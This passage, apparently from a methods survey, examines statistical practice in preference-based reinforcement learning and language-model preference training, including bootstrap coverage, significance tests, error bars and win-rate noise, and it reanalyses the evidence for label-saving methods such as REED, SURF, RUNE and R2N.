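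Papers that use the IQM should also report the mean and the share of runs below a failure threshold set in advance. That share needs an interval too. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, works even when no run fails. Its upper limit is then $3.84/(n+3.84)$ for $n$ runs, so zero failures in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, and zero in five with up to 43%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses Wilson intervals for the probability that a run reaches a later stage of its task. For zero successes in 50 runs, the upper limit is 7.1%.

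### How many runs the bootstrap needs

Published advice on the bootstrap seems to conflict. In their 2018 tutorial, Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs per method, and their 2019 guide raises the minimum to 50. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for experiments with three to ten runs per task. They tested it by drawing small sets of runs from 200 runs of DER on each game and checking how often the 95% interval contained the score for all 200. With ten runs per game, it did so about 95% of the time.

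Both can be right because Colas and colleagues studied one task at a time, while Agarwal and colleagues pooled 26 games. The bootstrap makes two errors in small samples, and pooling reduces only one.

First, the bootstrap underestimates the spread. Resampling from $n$ runs gives a standard error that is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, or 18% with three runs and 5% with ten. Hesterberg points out that $n$ is the number of runs per task, so adding tasks doesn't correct this. He once taught the bootstrap to British officials whose survey of welfare cheating had two people in each stratum. Their standard errors would have been 29% too small however many strata they had.

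The second error is that the bootstrap ignores uncertainty in the estimated spread. A t-test accounts for it by using a higher threshold for small samples. Pooling does help with this error, because estimates that are too low on some tasks offset those that are too high on others.

For normally distributed scores, these two errors lead to the coverage shown below. Coverage is how often a nominal 95% bootstrap interval for a method's mean contains the true value. The figures for one task with five or more runs follow from Hesterberg's results, and the others follow from the same reasoning.

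| Runs per task | One task | Four equally variable tasks | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 85% | 89% |
| 5 | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| 20 | 93% | 94% | 94% |

PbRL papers often pool four to six tasks, so their coverage should be near that in the middle column. If one task is much noisier than the others, coverage falls towards that in the first column. In the example, almost all of A's uncertainty comes from the first task. A t-based interval for A's mean runs from 0.33 to 0.89, nearly twice as wide as the bootstrap interval of 0.44 to 0.74. The t-based interval is only approximate because the scores are skewed, but it accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from four runs.

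With three runs on one task, a redraw has a 1 in 27 chance (3.7%) of picking the lowest run all three times. That is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end, so the "95% interval" is just the range from the lowest score to the highest. This range misses the true mean when all three scores fall on the same side of it. If scores are equally likely to fall above or below the true mean, that happens a quarter of the time, which is why coverage is 75%.

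*How Much, Then Where* (2026), on training language-model agents, illustrates this problem. It compares two methods on three benchmarks with three seeds each, and computes intervals by resampling the seeds and then the test items within each seed. All three intervals exclude zero. But when one method leads on all three seeds, resampling the seeds cannot reverse the lead, and two equal methods would produce such a one-sided result a quarter of the time. The paper acknowledges that the intervals' coverage is approximate and gives more weight to the new method's lead in all nine comparisons. This is better evidence, because if the comparisons are independent, one of two equal methods would lead in all nine only 0.4% of the time.

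Having only three runs per task does less harm when there are many tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) pools 56 Atari games with three runs each. The table suggests coverage of about 89% for this design. One of Hesterberg's remedies corrects the first error by drawing one fewer run per task than the experiment had. With many tasks, this brings coverage close to 95%. It doesn't help with three runs on a single task, because the interval still extends from the lowest score to the highest.

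### Welch's t-test, rank tests and the bootstrap

In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues compared six statistical tests on simulated scores: the ordinary t-test, Welch's t-test, the bootstrap, the Mann-Whitney test, the ranked t-test and a permutation test. The Mann-Whitney test ranks all the runs and checks whether one method's runs tend to rank higher, while the ranked t-test applies a t-test to the ranks. The permutation test shuffles runs between methods, as AdaStop does. The table shows how often each test detected a true difference of one standard deviation; the ordinary t-test performed much like Welch's. The skewed scores follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of high values.

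| Test | Normal, 3 runs | Normal, 5 runs | Normal, 10 runs | Normal, 20 runs | Skewed, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | 12% | 27% | 55% | 86% | 65% |
| Mann-Whitney | 0% | 21% | 51% | 86% | 77% |
| Ranked t-test | 26% | 29% | 55% | 85% | 80% |
| Permutation | 25% | 30% | 56% | 87% | 67% |
| Bootstrap | 41% | 46% | 65% | 89% | 73% |

In small samples, the bootstrap declares too many differences of every kind, which makes it seem the most powerful test. By the reasoning behind the coverage table, its false-positive rate for two equal methods is about 18% with three runs each, 12% with five, 8% with ten and 6% with twenty. In the 2018 tutorial's HalfCheetah pilot, for example, with five runs per method, Welch's test gave p = 0.10, while the bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero. The tutorial prints this interval as 795 to 2,692 points, but its means and standard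 deviations imply a lower limit nearer 75, so the 795 is probably a misprint.

With three runs per method, the Mann-Whitney test can't find a significant difference at the 0.05 level. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every run of method A beats every run of method B, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The same result is significant under the ranked t-test, so that test's false-positive rate with three runs is 10%.

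Colas and colleagues also found high false-positive rates for both rank tests when one method's scores were skewed and the other's symmetric, and the rates rose with more runs. But they gave the two distributions equal medians and counted every rejection as an error. The Mann-Whitney statistic, divided by the number of pairs, is the probability of improvement, which can differ from 50% even when the medians are equal, so many of these rejections would be correct for a claim about that probability. The rank tests also gave genuine false positives more than 10% of the time at every sample size when the scores were two-peaked and their spreads differed by a factor of two.

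The guide's warning against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs probably comes from a flaw in its code. With two runs per method, such a test can't give a p-value below 1/3, but the guide's version detected a difference of half a standard deviation 30% of the time. This would happen if the code didn't count the observed split. A correctly counted permutation test keeps false positives at or below 5% for any number of runs, if equal methods have identical score distributions.

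Welch's test was the most robust overall, though its false-positive rate rose to around 10% in some cases with skewed scores. Colas and colleagues therefore suggest testing at the 1% level when in doubt. Equal numbers of runs also help, because similar skews in the two methods then largely cancel in the difference, though not if only one method is prone to failures. A cautious choice for PbRL is Welch's test for a difference in means, with a correctly counted permutation test as a check.

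### Intervals for the difference

Many papers draw a separate interval around each method and leave readers to check whether the intervals overlap. This is a poor test because it misses too many real differences. If the methods have equal standard errors, requiring two 95% intervals not to overlap is equivalent to testing at about the 0.6% level. An experiment with 80% power to detect a difference at the 5% level would then detect it only about half the time.

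Bars of one standard error lead to the opposite mistake. Two equal methods will have non-overlapping bars about 16% of the time, even with enough runs to estimate the spread well.

An interval for the difference avoids both problems and shows how large the difference could be. With five runs per game on Atari 100k, Agarwal and colleagues put the DrQ variant's median lead over DER between 0.01 and 0.21, and SPR's median lead over the DrQ variant between −0.09 and 0.18. The second interval includes zero, but it also includes leads twice as large as SPR's actual average lead of 0.08, so it doesn't show that the two methods are equal. Showing equality would take an equivalence test.

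Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that some of their intervals overlap. They argue that the comparisons still favour their method because, from the second round of feedback onward, its interquartile mean (IQM) was at least as high as every baseline's at every iteration. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one lucky set of nine runs can stay ahead throughout.

### For and against significance tests

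Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests. They object that a test reduces the evidence to a yes or no, that readers mistake "not significant" for "no difference", and that with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes significant. Colas and colleagues argue that a claim of superiority needs a test, because a test limits how often researchers report differences that don't exist.

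The disagreement is mostly about presentation, because a difference is significant at the 5% level exactly when its 95% interval excludes zero. Agarwal and colleagues use intervals this way themselves when they describe SPR's early lead over DER as not statistically significant. The interval also shows the size of the difference, which addresses their objections about trivial effects and false claims of equality. For one planned comparison, a p-value adds little to the interval.

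Intervals don't remove the problem of multiple comparisons, so a paper that makes many comparisons should report corrected p-values or use wider intervals, such as 99% intervals for five comparisons. A test is also better when the summary has no reliable interval, as with the IQM of five runs on one task, because a permutation test can still compare the two methods without relying on the bootstrap.

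Agarwal and colleagues also mention a rule that calls a result "statistically meaningful" if the upper end of the interval for the probability of improvement is above 75%. Noisy results and small numbers of runs make this rule easier to pass, because they widen the interval and raise its upper end. Requiring the lower end to be above a chosen threshold would be more demanding.

### What the shading on a plot means

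Learning curves usually have a shaded band, which may show the standard deviation of the runs, or the standard error or confidence interval of their average. For runs with a standard deviation of 16 points, the band extends this far on each side:

| Runs | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 7.2 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 16 | 5.1 | 11.4 |
| 20 | 16 | 3.6 | 7.5 |

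With five runs, plotting standard errors instead of 95% confidence intervals makes error bars nearly three times narrower. The conference checklist reproduced in *RL-IF* (2026), a paper on tracing the influence of training data, therefore asks authors to state which quantity their error bars show, how they calculated it and what sources of variation it includes. The paper's answer lists at least three seeds, standard errors in the tables and error bars in the figures, but does not define the bars in the figures. With three runs, a range of one standard error either side of the sample mean contains the true mean only about 58% of the time. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) answers the same question more completely by specifying 95% intervals from a stratified bootstrap over runs.

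The checklist also warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. On the hammering task, MRN averaged 67% success with a standard deviation of 40 points, so a band of one standard deviation would reach 107%. Tanaka and Mahmood prefer a band from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which stays within the observed scores. With five runs, this band covers almost the full range of the data, and even the full range contains only two-thirds of future runs on average. Like Colas and colleagues, they recommend drawing every learning curve when the sample is small. Tanaka and Mahmood found such a plot readable even with 100 runs.

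### A reporting template

This template uses the two invented methods from the start of the section:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | New runs of A have a higher mean score than new runs of B on these two tasks with 500 labels |
| What counts as a run | New initialisation, environment randomness, queries and labels; four per method and task; no runs excluded |
| Score | Average of the last five scheduled evaluations, 20 episodes each, rescaled with fixed constants |
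| Every run, Task 1 | A: 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9. B: 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 |
| Every run, Task 2 | A: 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7. B: 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Main result | A minus B, difference in means: 0.00, 95% interval −0.27 to 0.27 (Welch's method, averaged over tasks) |
| Failures (below 0.3) | Task 1: A 1 of 4 (5–70%), B 0 of 4 (0–49%). Task 2: none for either method (0–49% each) |
| Other summaries | IQM 0.65 and 0.625; probability that A beats B, 66%; no bootstrap intervals, because four runs on two tasks are too few |
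| Comparisons made | One planned; no correction needed |
| Plots | Every learning curve, with the mean in bold |
| Data | A file with the method, task, seed, label budget, training step and score of every evaluation |

With larger samples, papers should report bootstrap intervals for the summaries and can put the run scores in an appendix. They still need to publish the scores, because rerunning the same seeds may not reproduce them. When Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds, the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, because the graphics processors introduced randomness that the seeds did not control.

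## How strong the published evidence on label savings is

Most of PEBBLE's successors add one component to it and report better scores from the same number of labels. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the reward model's confident predictions to label extra pairs of clips, and crops clips to create more training examples. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) describes RUNE, which gives the agent a bonus for visiting states where the reward models' predictions differ. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) presents REED, which also trains the reward model to predict what happens next, so that it learns from unlabelled behaviour.

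Two more recent methods take different approaches. SDP (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024, *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*) first trains the reward model to give random behaviour the lowest possible reward. R2N (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2025, *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*) repeatedly prunes and regrows connections in its networks so that they learn to ignore irrelevant inputs.

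| Method | Runs | Tasks | Labels per run | Rater | Error bars | Tests | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 5 | 6 robot-arm, 3 locomotion | 100 or 1,000 (locomotion); 400 on Window Open | Simulated, error-free | Standard deviation | None reported | Confidence threshold varies by task; PEBBLE keeps its original settings |
| RUNE | 5 | 7 robot-arm | 500–20,000 | Simulated, error-free | Standard deviation | None reported | Best of three decay rates for the bonus; PEBBLE keeps its original settings |
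| REED | 10 | 3 locomotion, 2 robot-arm | 50–2,000 (locomotion); 2,500–20,000 (arm) | Six simulated types | Standard deviation, according to the captions | None reported | REED's settings vary by task; rivals keep theirs |
| SDP | 5 | 4 control, 5 robot-arm | Varies by task; 40 or 48 with people | Simulated, error-free; 16 people | 95% interval | Welch | Better of two output functions for every method |
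| R2N | 14 in the main comparison, 5 elsewhere | 5 control | 400–10,000 | Simulated, error-free | Standard error | One-sided Welch | Grid search for R2N; rivals use default PbRL settings |

The table covers prominent PEBBLE successors and newer papers that rerun them. It isn't a systematic survey, so it can't show how common any practice is. RIME and UBP2, described earlier, each used ten runs. Results from other groups' reruns of a sixth method, MRN, appear below.

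Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on language models, and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithm on people other than the authors. Their list includes the REED paper twice, once with human participants and once without, but removing either entry leaves the share near one half.

### One REED comparison, step by step

For the Cheetah running task with 1,000 labels from an error-free rater, Metcalf and colleagues report scores of 0.87 (0.18) for PEBBLE and 0.93 (0.20) for "distillation", one of REED's two variants. Each score is a return normalised relative to SAC and averaged over all of training. REED could therefore score higher because it learns faster, even if its final return is no higher.

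According to the caption, the brackets are standard deviations over ten seeds. On that reading, the standard error of the 0.06 lead is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18^2 + 0.20^2}{10}} \approx 0.085.$$

Welch's method multiplies this by 2.1 to get the 95% margin, so the interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.24. If the true lead were 0.06, ten runs of each method would detect it about one time in ten. For 80% power, the formula for sample size gives

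$$n \approx 15.7 \times \frac{(0.18^2+0.20^2)/2}{0.06^2} \approx 158,$$

or about 160 runs per method after the t-test adjustment. Averaging REED's lead over all six simulated raters narrows the interval but doesn't settle the matter, because the lead falls to 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10.

There is some reason to doubt the caption. In the same group's comparison of human and simulated labels, the bracketed figures mostly measured how much agents improved during training. REED's bracketed figures are also suspiciously similar. The six for PEBBLE on Cheetah at 1,000 labels, one for each rater, all lie between 0.16 and 0.20. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter, so six independent sets of runs would agree this closely only a few times in a hundred. On Walker at 500 labels, the six lie between 0.17 and 0.19. This pattern could also arise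 if the runs for different raters shared much of their randomness.

If the brackets measure the spread over training steps, the calculation above is invalid. An agent that improves from 0.5 to 1.0 has a large spread over training even if every run follows the same curve. Ten runs could have nearly identical averages or very different ones and still produce a bracket of 0.18. If the brackets pool the variation over runs and steps, the spread between runs is no larger than the bracketed value, and the interval of −0.12 to 0.24 is too wide. Publishing the ten run averages for each method would let readers calculate the spread between runs directly.

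The evidence for REED is much stronger when there are very few labels. At 50 labels on Cheetah, PEBBLE scores 0.35 (0.11) and REED's distillation variant scores 0.63 (0.23). If the caption is right, REED leads by 0.28, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.45.

### Sixfold and tenfold savings

Metcalf and colleagues report that REED with 50 labels performs as well as existing methods with 500 on three locomotion tasks. The last column below gives a more direct estimate of how many labels PEBBLE would need to match each REED variant with 50, based on interpolating between their PEBBLE scores at the tested budgets.

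| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels | REED, 50 labels (distillation, contrastive) | Labels PEBBLE needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.66, 0.62 | 390, 340 |
| Cheetah | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.63, 0.70 | 170, 200 |
| Quadruped | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.65, 0.83 | 650, 950 |

The label saving is about sevenfold on Walker, under fourfold on Cheetah and at least thirteenfold on Quadruped. "Tenfold" is a fair rough average, but REED with 50 labels doesn't match PEBBLE with 500 on Walker or Cheetah. On Cheetah it does beat SURF and RUNE, which scored 0.56 and 0.61 with 500 labels. The Quadruped estimate is the least certain, because PEBBLE's score hardly rises between 200 and 500 labels.

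The Quadruped figures also conflict within the paper. At 50 labels, the main results list 0.31 for the contrastive variant and 0.83 for MRN, but the appendix lists 0.83 for the contrastive variant, with the same standard deviation that the main results list for MRN. The abstract matches the appendix, so the main results probably have the two columns swapped. At 1,000 labels on Walker, the two REED variants have identical scores and bracketed values for all six raters, which looks like a copying error.

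Park and colleagues claim that SURF uses about one-sixth as many labels as PEBBLE on Window Open, a robot-arm task. They report that SURF matched SAC with 400 labels and write that PEBBLE needs 2,500. The PEBBLE figure comes from the original PEBBLE paper, not from new runs alongside SURF. PEBBLE succeeded with 2,500 labels, but it might also succeed with 1,000. The sixfold figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on the saving than an estimate of it, and it has no uncertainty interval.

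### Large, tested differences in R2N

Muslimani and colleagues make tasks harder by adding random numbers to what the agent observes, until 70% or 90% of its inputs are irrelevant. They add R2N to PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE on five tasks and compare each combination with the original method over 14 runs. On Cheetah with 1,000 labels, PEBBLE has a final score of 238 and PEBBLE with R2N has 405, with standard errors of 14 and 17. The difference of 167 points has a 95% interval from 121 to 213. It is about 2.8 standard deviations, so four runs of each method would usually have been enough to detect it.

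R2N's lead in final score was significant in all 15 comparisons. However, Muslimani and colleagues used one-sided tests and mention no correction for multiple comparisons, so their p-values need adjusting. Doubled to make the tests two-sided, the largest p-value is 0.012. Twelve of the 15 comparisons remain significant under Bonferroni's correction (threshold 0.0033). All 15 remain significant under Holm's correction, as do all 30 tests when those on the average over training are included.

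Luck in tuning can't explain these leads either. The researchers searched five values of one R2N setting and three of another, but left the rival methods at their default PbRL settings. If all 15 combinations of settings were equally good and the winner was chosen using the published runs, luck would add about 0.46 standard deviations to R2N's lead. The smallest of the 15 leads is about 1.06 standard deviations.

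One-sided tests can hide a possible loss, here for R2N. With no added noise, PEBBLE scored 765 on Cheetah and R2N scored 710, over five runs each. The published one-sided p-value of 0.975 corresponds to a two-sided value of 0.05 in PEBBLE's favour, though it is easy to misread as an absence of evidence. The printed means and standard errors imply a two-sided value of about 0.03. The paper describes performance without noise as comparable.

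R2N's results are also weaker evidence about labels than about noisy inputs. On Cheetah with 90% noise, R2N scored 373 with 100 labels and PEBBLE scored 277 with 10,000. PEBBLE gained only 100 points from a hundredfold increase in labels, and R2N's scores did not rise steadily with more labels, so a shortage of labels was not the main obstacle for either method. The comparison is therefore poor evidence of a hundredfold saving in labels. Most of R2N's gain seems to come from pruning the agent's own networks. In five-run tests, PEBBLE scored 238 without pruning, 265 with pruning only in the reward model, 327 with pruning only in the agent and 385 with both.

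### What happens when other groups rerun the baselines

Scores for the same baseline are hard to compare across papers because the measures differ. For PrefPPO on Button Press with 20,000 labels, Liang and colleagues report a success rate of 0.46 and Metcalf and colleagues report 0.18. The first is the rate at the end of training and the second is an average over training, so the two may be consistent. Checking whether a method's lead over PEBBLE reappears in other papers is more informative.

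RUNE's lead mostly doesn't. In its original paper, RUNE beat the method it was added to in 12 of 14 settings and tied in the other two. When Metcalf and colleagues reran it with its published settings, it beat PEBBLE in six of ten settings and lost in four. These are the average scores from their reruns:

| Setting | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free rater, five tasks at two budgets | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
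| Four rater types, including two that make errors | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

If the Quadruped columns are swapped, MRN's 0.57 becomes 0.52. The second row covers a wider set of budgets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In the second row, SURF's lead nearly disappears, and RUNE and MRN fall behind PEBBLE.

SURF's advantage reappeared at very small label budgets with an error-free rater. At 50 labels, it beat PEBBLE 0.47 to 0.21 on Walker and 0.55 to 0.35 on Cheetah, leads of about five and three standard errors if the bracketed figures are standard deviations between runs. At 500 labels, it led only 0.78 to 0.74 on Walker and lost 0.56 to 0.86 on Cheetah. These results support the claim that SURF saves labels when there are very few, but they don't support using it at every budget.

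Muslimani and colleagues also ran the unmodified methods 14 times each. These are the final scores:

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 660 | 681 | 675 |
| Walker | 341 | 284 | 339 |
| Cheetah | 238 | 260 | 202 |
| Quadruped | 185 | 197 | 190 |
| Humanoid | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Neither SURF nor RUNE consistently outperforms PEBBLE in these reruns. The R2N paper reports that PEBBLE performed comparably to the others, and Muslimani and Taylor say the same of their own baselines. Neither paper includes an equivalence test, and R2N's noisy tasks are an unusual setting for SURF and RUNE. The reruns are still useful alongside the original papers because the researchers who ran them have no obvious stake in whether SURF or RUNE beats PEBBLE.

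### What extra runs changed

Researchers seldom add runs to a comparison they have already completed, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues went from three runs to nine in their study of repairing reward functions. If two methods each have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the added runs cut the 95% margin of error on the difference between them from about $2.3\sigma$ to $1.0\sigma$. They also changed what the study's summary statistic, the interquartile mean (IQM), measured, because in one environment the IQM trims nothing from three runs but drops four of nine.

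The R2N paper shows how much average scores can differ between a five-run comparison and a fourteen-run one. PEBBLE with R2N averaged 356 over five runs and 309 over fourteen on Quadruped, and 155 and 128 on Humanoid. On Quadruped, its lead over PEBBLE's fourteen-run score of 185 shrank by 27%, from 170 points to 124. The evidence for that lead became much stronger, however, because the standard error of R2N's average fell from 73 to 29. A two-sided Welch test against the same PEBBLE score gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the five-run average and about 0.001 for the fourteen-run average.

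### Many weak comparisons together

PbRL researchers can reasonably object that judging each task separately is too harsh. Suppose a method's true advantage is half a standard deviation on each of ten tasks, with five runs of each method per task. A t-test on a single task would detect that advantage only about 11% of the time. Averaging over all ten tasks reduces the standard error of the estimated advantage from 0.63 to 0.20 standard deviations, which raises the chance of detecting it to about 70%. A paper can therefore make a good case overall even if all its individual comparisons are inconclusive.

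REED passes a test of this kind. The test averages the contrastive variant's lead over PEBBLE across the two budgets in the main results for each task, then treats the five tasks as five observations, so it doesn't rely on the doubtful brackets. The average lead is 0.18, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.30. Correcting the apparent swap on Quadruped gives 0.24, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. Both intervals exclude zero, but five tasks are a small sample and REED's settings varied by task. The distillation variant is less dependable because it collapsed on both robot-arm tasks, learning to represent every state the same way.

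The evidence for SDP also holds up. Muslimani and Taylor added it to four methods on nine tasks and found a significant improvement, in either final performance or the average over training, in 23 of 36 comparisons. Counting a gain on either measure raises the false-positive rate, but if SDP made no difference, only about two to four of the 36 comparisons would be expected to favour it. The comparisons aren't independent, because all four methods build on PEBBLE, but that is unlikely to account for so many improvements. The researchers also gave the rival methods SDP's 50,000 steps of random behaviour, so access to extra data doesn't explain the gain.

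SDP's test with people is small but well designed. Seven people labelled clips for a pendulum task and twelve for Cartpole, and each person supplied the labels for one run of SDP and one of PEBBLE. The spread between runs therefore includes differences between raters. With only 40 and 48 labels per run, SDP was significantly better than PEBBLE on both tasks, in final performance or in average performance over training.

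RUNE has 12 wins and no losses, a record it would achieve about once in 4,000 attempts if the methods were equal and each setting were a coin toss. However, some of the wins depend on one run. On Door Close with 500 labels, PEBBLE's mean success rate over five runs is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4, while RUNE's score is perfect. PEBBLE's figures are only possible if four runs were near-perfect and one failed almost completely. The same is true of Sweep Into with 10,000 labels.

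Tuning weakens the RUNE result further. Liang and colleagues tried three decay rates and reported the best results. If they chose the rate separately for each setting, and RUNE were only as good as the baseline, the best of the three versions would still win 75% of the time and would win all 12 comparisons about 3% of the time. The 12 wins also come from only seven tasks. If results on the same task tend to agree, it is more accurate to count seven wins, which would happen by chance 13% of the time.

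Adding tasks doesn't remove this bias. In the example with ten tasks and five runs, a method with no advantage would pass a 5% significance test nearly half the time if its developers picked the best of three settings on each task and reported the same runs they had used to pick it.

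## Comparing methods for training language models

Researchers usually compare language models by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. The judge is sometimes a person but more often another language model. When the true win rate is near 50% and the prompts are independent, the 95% margin with $k$ prompts is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{k}},$$

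which comes to 4.4 points for 500 prompts. Telling a true win rate of 52% from 50% with 80% power takes about 4,900 prompts. A true win rate of 55% takes about 780, and 60% takes about 190.

### A win rate compares two trained models

These margins cover only the choice of prompts. A claim about two training methods also has to include the variation between runs.

That variation can be large. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same data with different seeds. In their most extreme case, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. For five normally distributed scores, a nine-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points, close to the 4.4 from the Greek fine-tuning runs described earlier. Both studies used supervised fine-tuning,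 so the figures for preference training could differ.

Suppose that retraining either method shifts the win rate with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run of each method and 500 prompts, the standard error is then

$$\sqrt{3^2+3^2+2.2^2}\approx 4.8 \text{ points},$$

and the 95% margin is 9.4 points, not 4.4. Using 4,900 prompts reduces it only to 8.4. A test that ignores the runs also gets worse as prompts are added. If the two methods are equally good, it will report a significant difference 36% of the time with 500 prompts and 74% of the time with 4,900, because more prompts measure the luck of those two runs more precisely. Five pairs of runs, each judged on its own 100 prompts, need the same 500 verdicts and have a standard error of 2.9 points.

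### Ties and repeated prompts

Suppose model A wins on 165 of 500 prompts, model B wins on 135, and the judge calls 200 ties. A's win rate is 33% if ties count as losses, 53% if they count as half, and 55% if the analyst drops them. An author could also use the same results to write that A "wins or ties" 73% of the time. Dropping ties gives A a larger lead than counting them as half, but also a larger standard error, so A is 1.7 standard errors ahead either way. Papers should therefore publish the numbers of wins, losses and ties.

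Several answers to the same prompt are not independent. If each of 100 prompts gets five pairs of answers, and verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 500 verdicts provide as much information as about 227 independent ones, and the margin of error is 6.5 percentage points.

As in *VANTAGE-Bench*, the "seeds" in a paper can be repeated tests of one trained model. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports means and 95% intervals over five seeds, which change only how each trained model samples its answers. The paper correctly describes the variation across these seeds as sampling variability.

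### Human raters and judge models

Raters make mistakes, but they also differ in taste. Suppose ten raters each judge 50 prompts, and the share of prompts on which they would prefer model A's answer has a standard deviation of 10 points across raters. Accounting for this variation raises the margin of error on the win rate from 4.4 points to about 7.5. If 50 raters judge ten prompts each, the margin is about 5.1 points for the same number of verdicts. The analysis should treat raters as a source of variation, for example by resampling whole raters in a bootstrap.

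Judge models are noisy too. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) compares each pair of models twice with independent judgements, and the two models' win rates do not add up to 100%. Software settings can also change the results. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a reward model that agreed with the recorded preferences on 753 of 985 prompts when it processed them one at a time, and on 764 in batches of 20.

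Random mistakes shrink the lead. If a judge picks the truly better answer with probability $a$ and the true win rate is $w$, the observed win rate is

$$w_{\text{obs}} = a\,w + (1-a)(1-w).$$

If a judge is right 70% of the time, a true win rate of 60% is measured as 54%. Every lead over 50% shrinks to 40% of its real size, so detecting it takes about six times as many prompts as it would with a perfect judge. Detecting a true win rate of 52% takes about 31,000 prompts.

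Using more prompts reduces the effect of random mistakes but does not correct for a judge that consistently favours one method's style. An experiment by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, shows how much the choice of judge can matter. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways. Offline DPO learned from answers by the starting model, and online DPO from answers by the current model. Semi-online DPO updated the answering model every five or ten steps. GRPO, an online reinforcement learning algorithm, sampled several answers to each prompt and compared each answer's reward with the group's average. Two versions of GPT-4 then judged the results.

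| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | ArenaHard, GPT-4-1106 | ArenaHard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, 5 steps | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

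On ArenaHard, online DPO beats GRPO by 5.1 points when GPT-4-1106 is the judge and loses by 3.9 when GPT-4o is the judge. Both gaps exceed their 95% margins of error of about 2.4 points. Each margin of error is valid for its own judge but doesn't account for how results vary between judges.

The problem may be worse when one judge both supplies the training signal and grades the result. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) used DPO to train models to describe another model's internal state in words, with Qwen3-32B providing most of the reward and the final score. Over four rounds, one model's score rose from 0.39 to 0.62, while the share of its outputs that were mostly repeated phrases rose from 1.5% to 37%. The later outputs may well contain more information, but a human reader might not call them better.

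A panel of judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes. By the formula for correlated measurements given earlier, five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that above 1.7. Afrin and Shihab also prove that agreement within a panel can't reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores look exactly as they would if long answers were better. Detecting the shared error requires outside evidence, such as human verdicts on a random sample of the same answers from both methods.

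### Seventeen algorithms in 3,500 runs

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) trained a Gemma model with two billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful and harmless answers. They used more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. The abstract gives the number of algorithms as 17, the introduction gives it as 16, and the table of win rates has 18 rows.

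The 3,500 runs were a search over hyperparameters. The paper describes trying three values for each of three hyperparameters per algorithm, which comes to about 1,460 runs across 18 algorithms and three combinations of task and reward. The actual search was evidently larger, because some of the best learning rates listed are not among the three values described. Spangher and colleagues report no repeated runs of the same configuration, so there is no estimate of how much a result would change on retraining. Five new runs of each winning configuration would have added 270 runs, or 8%.

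These are some of the win rates over the starting model, with a larger Gemma model as judge:

| Algorithm | Summaries | Helpful and harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

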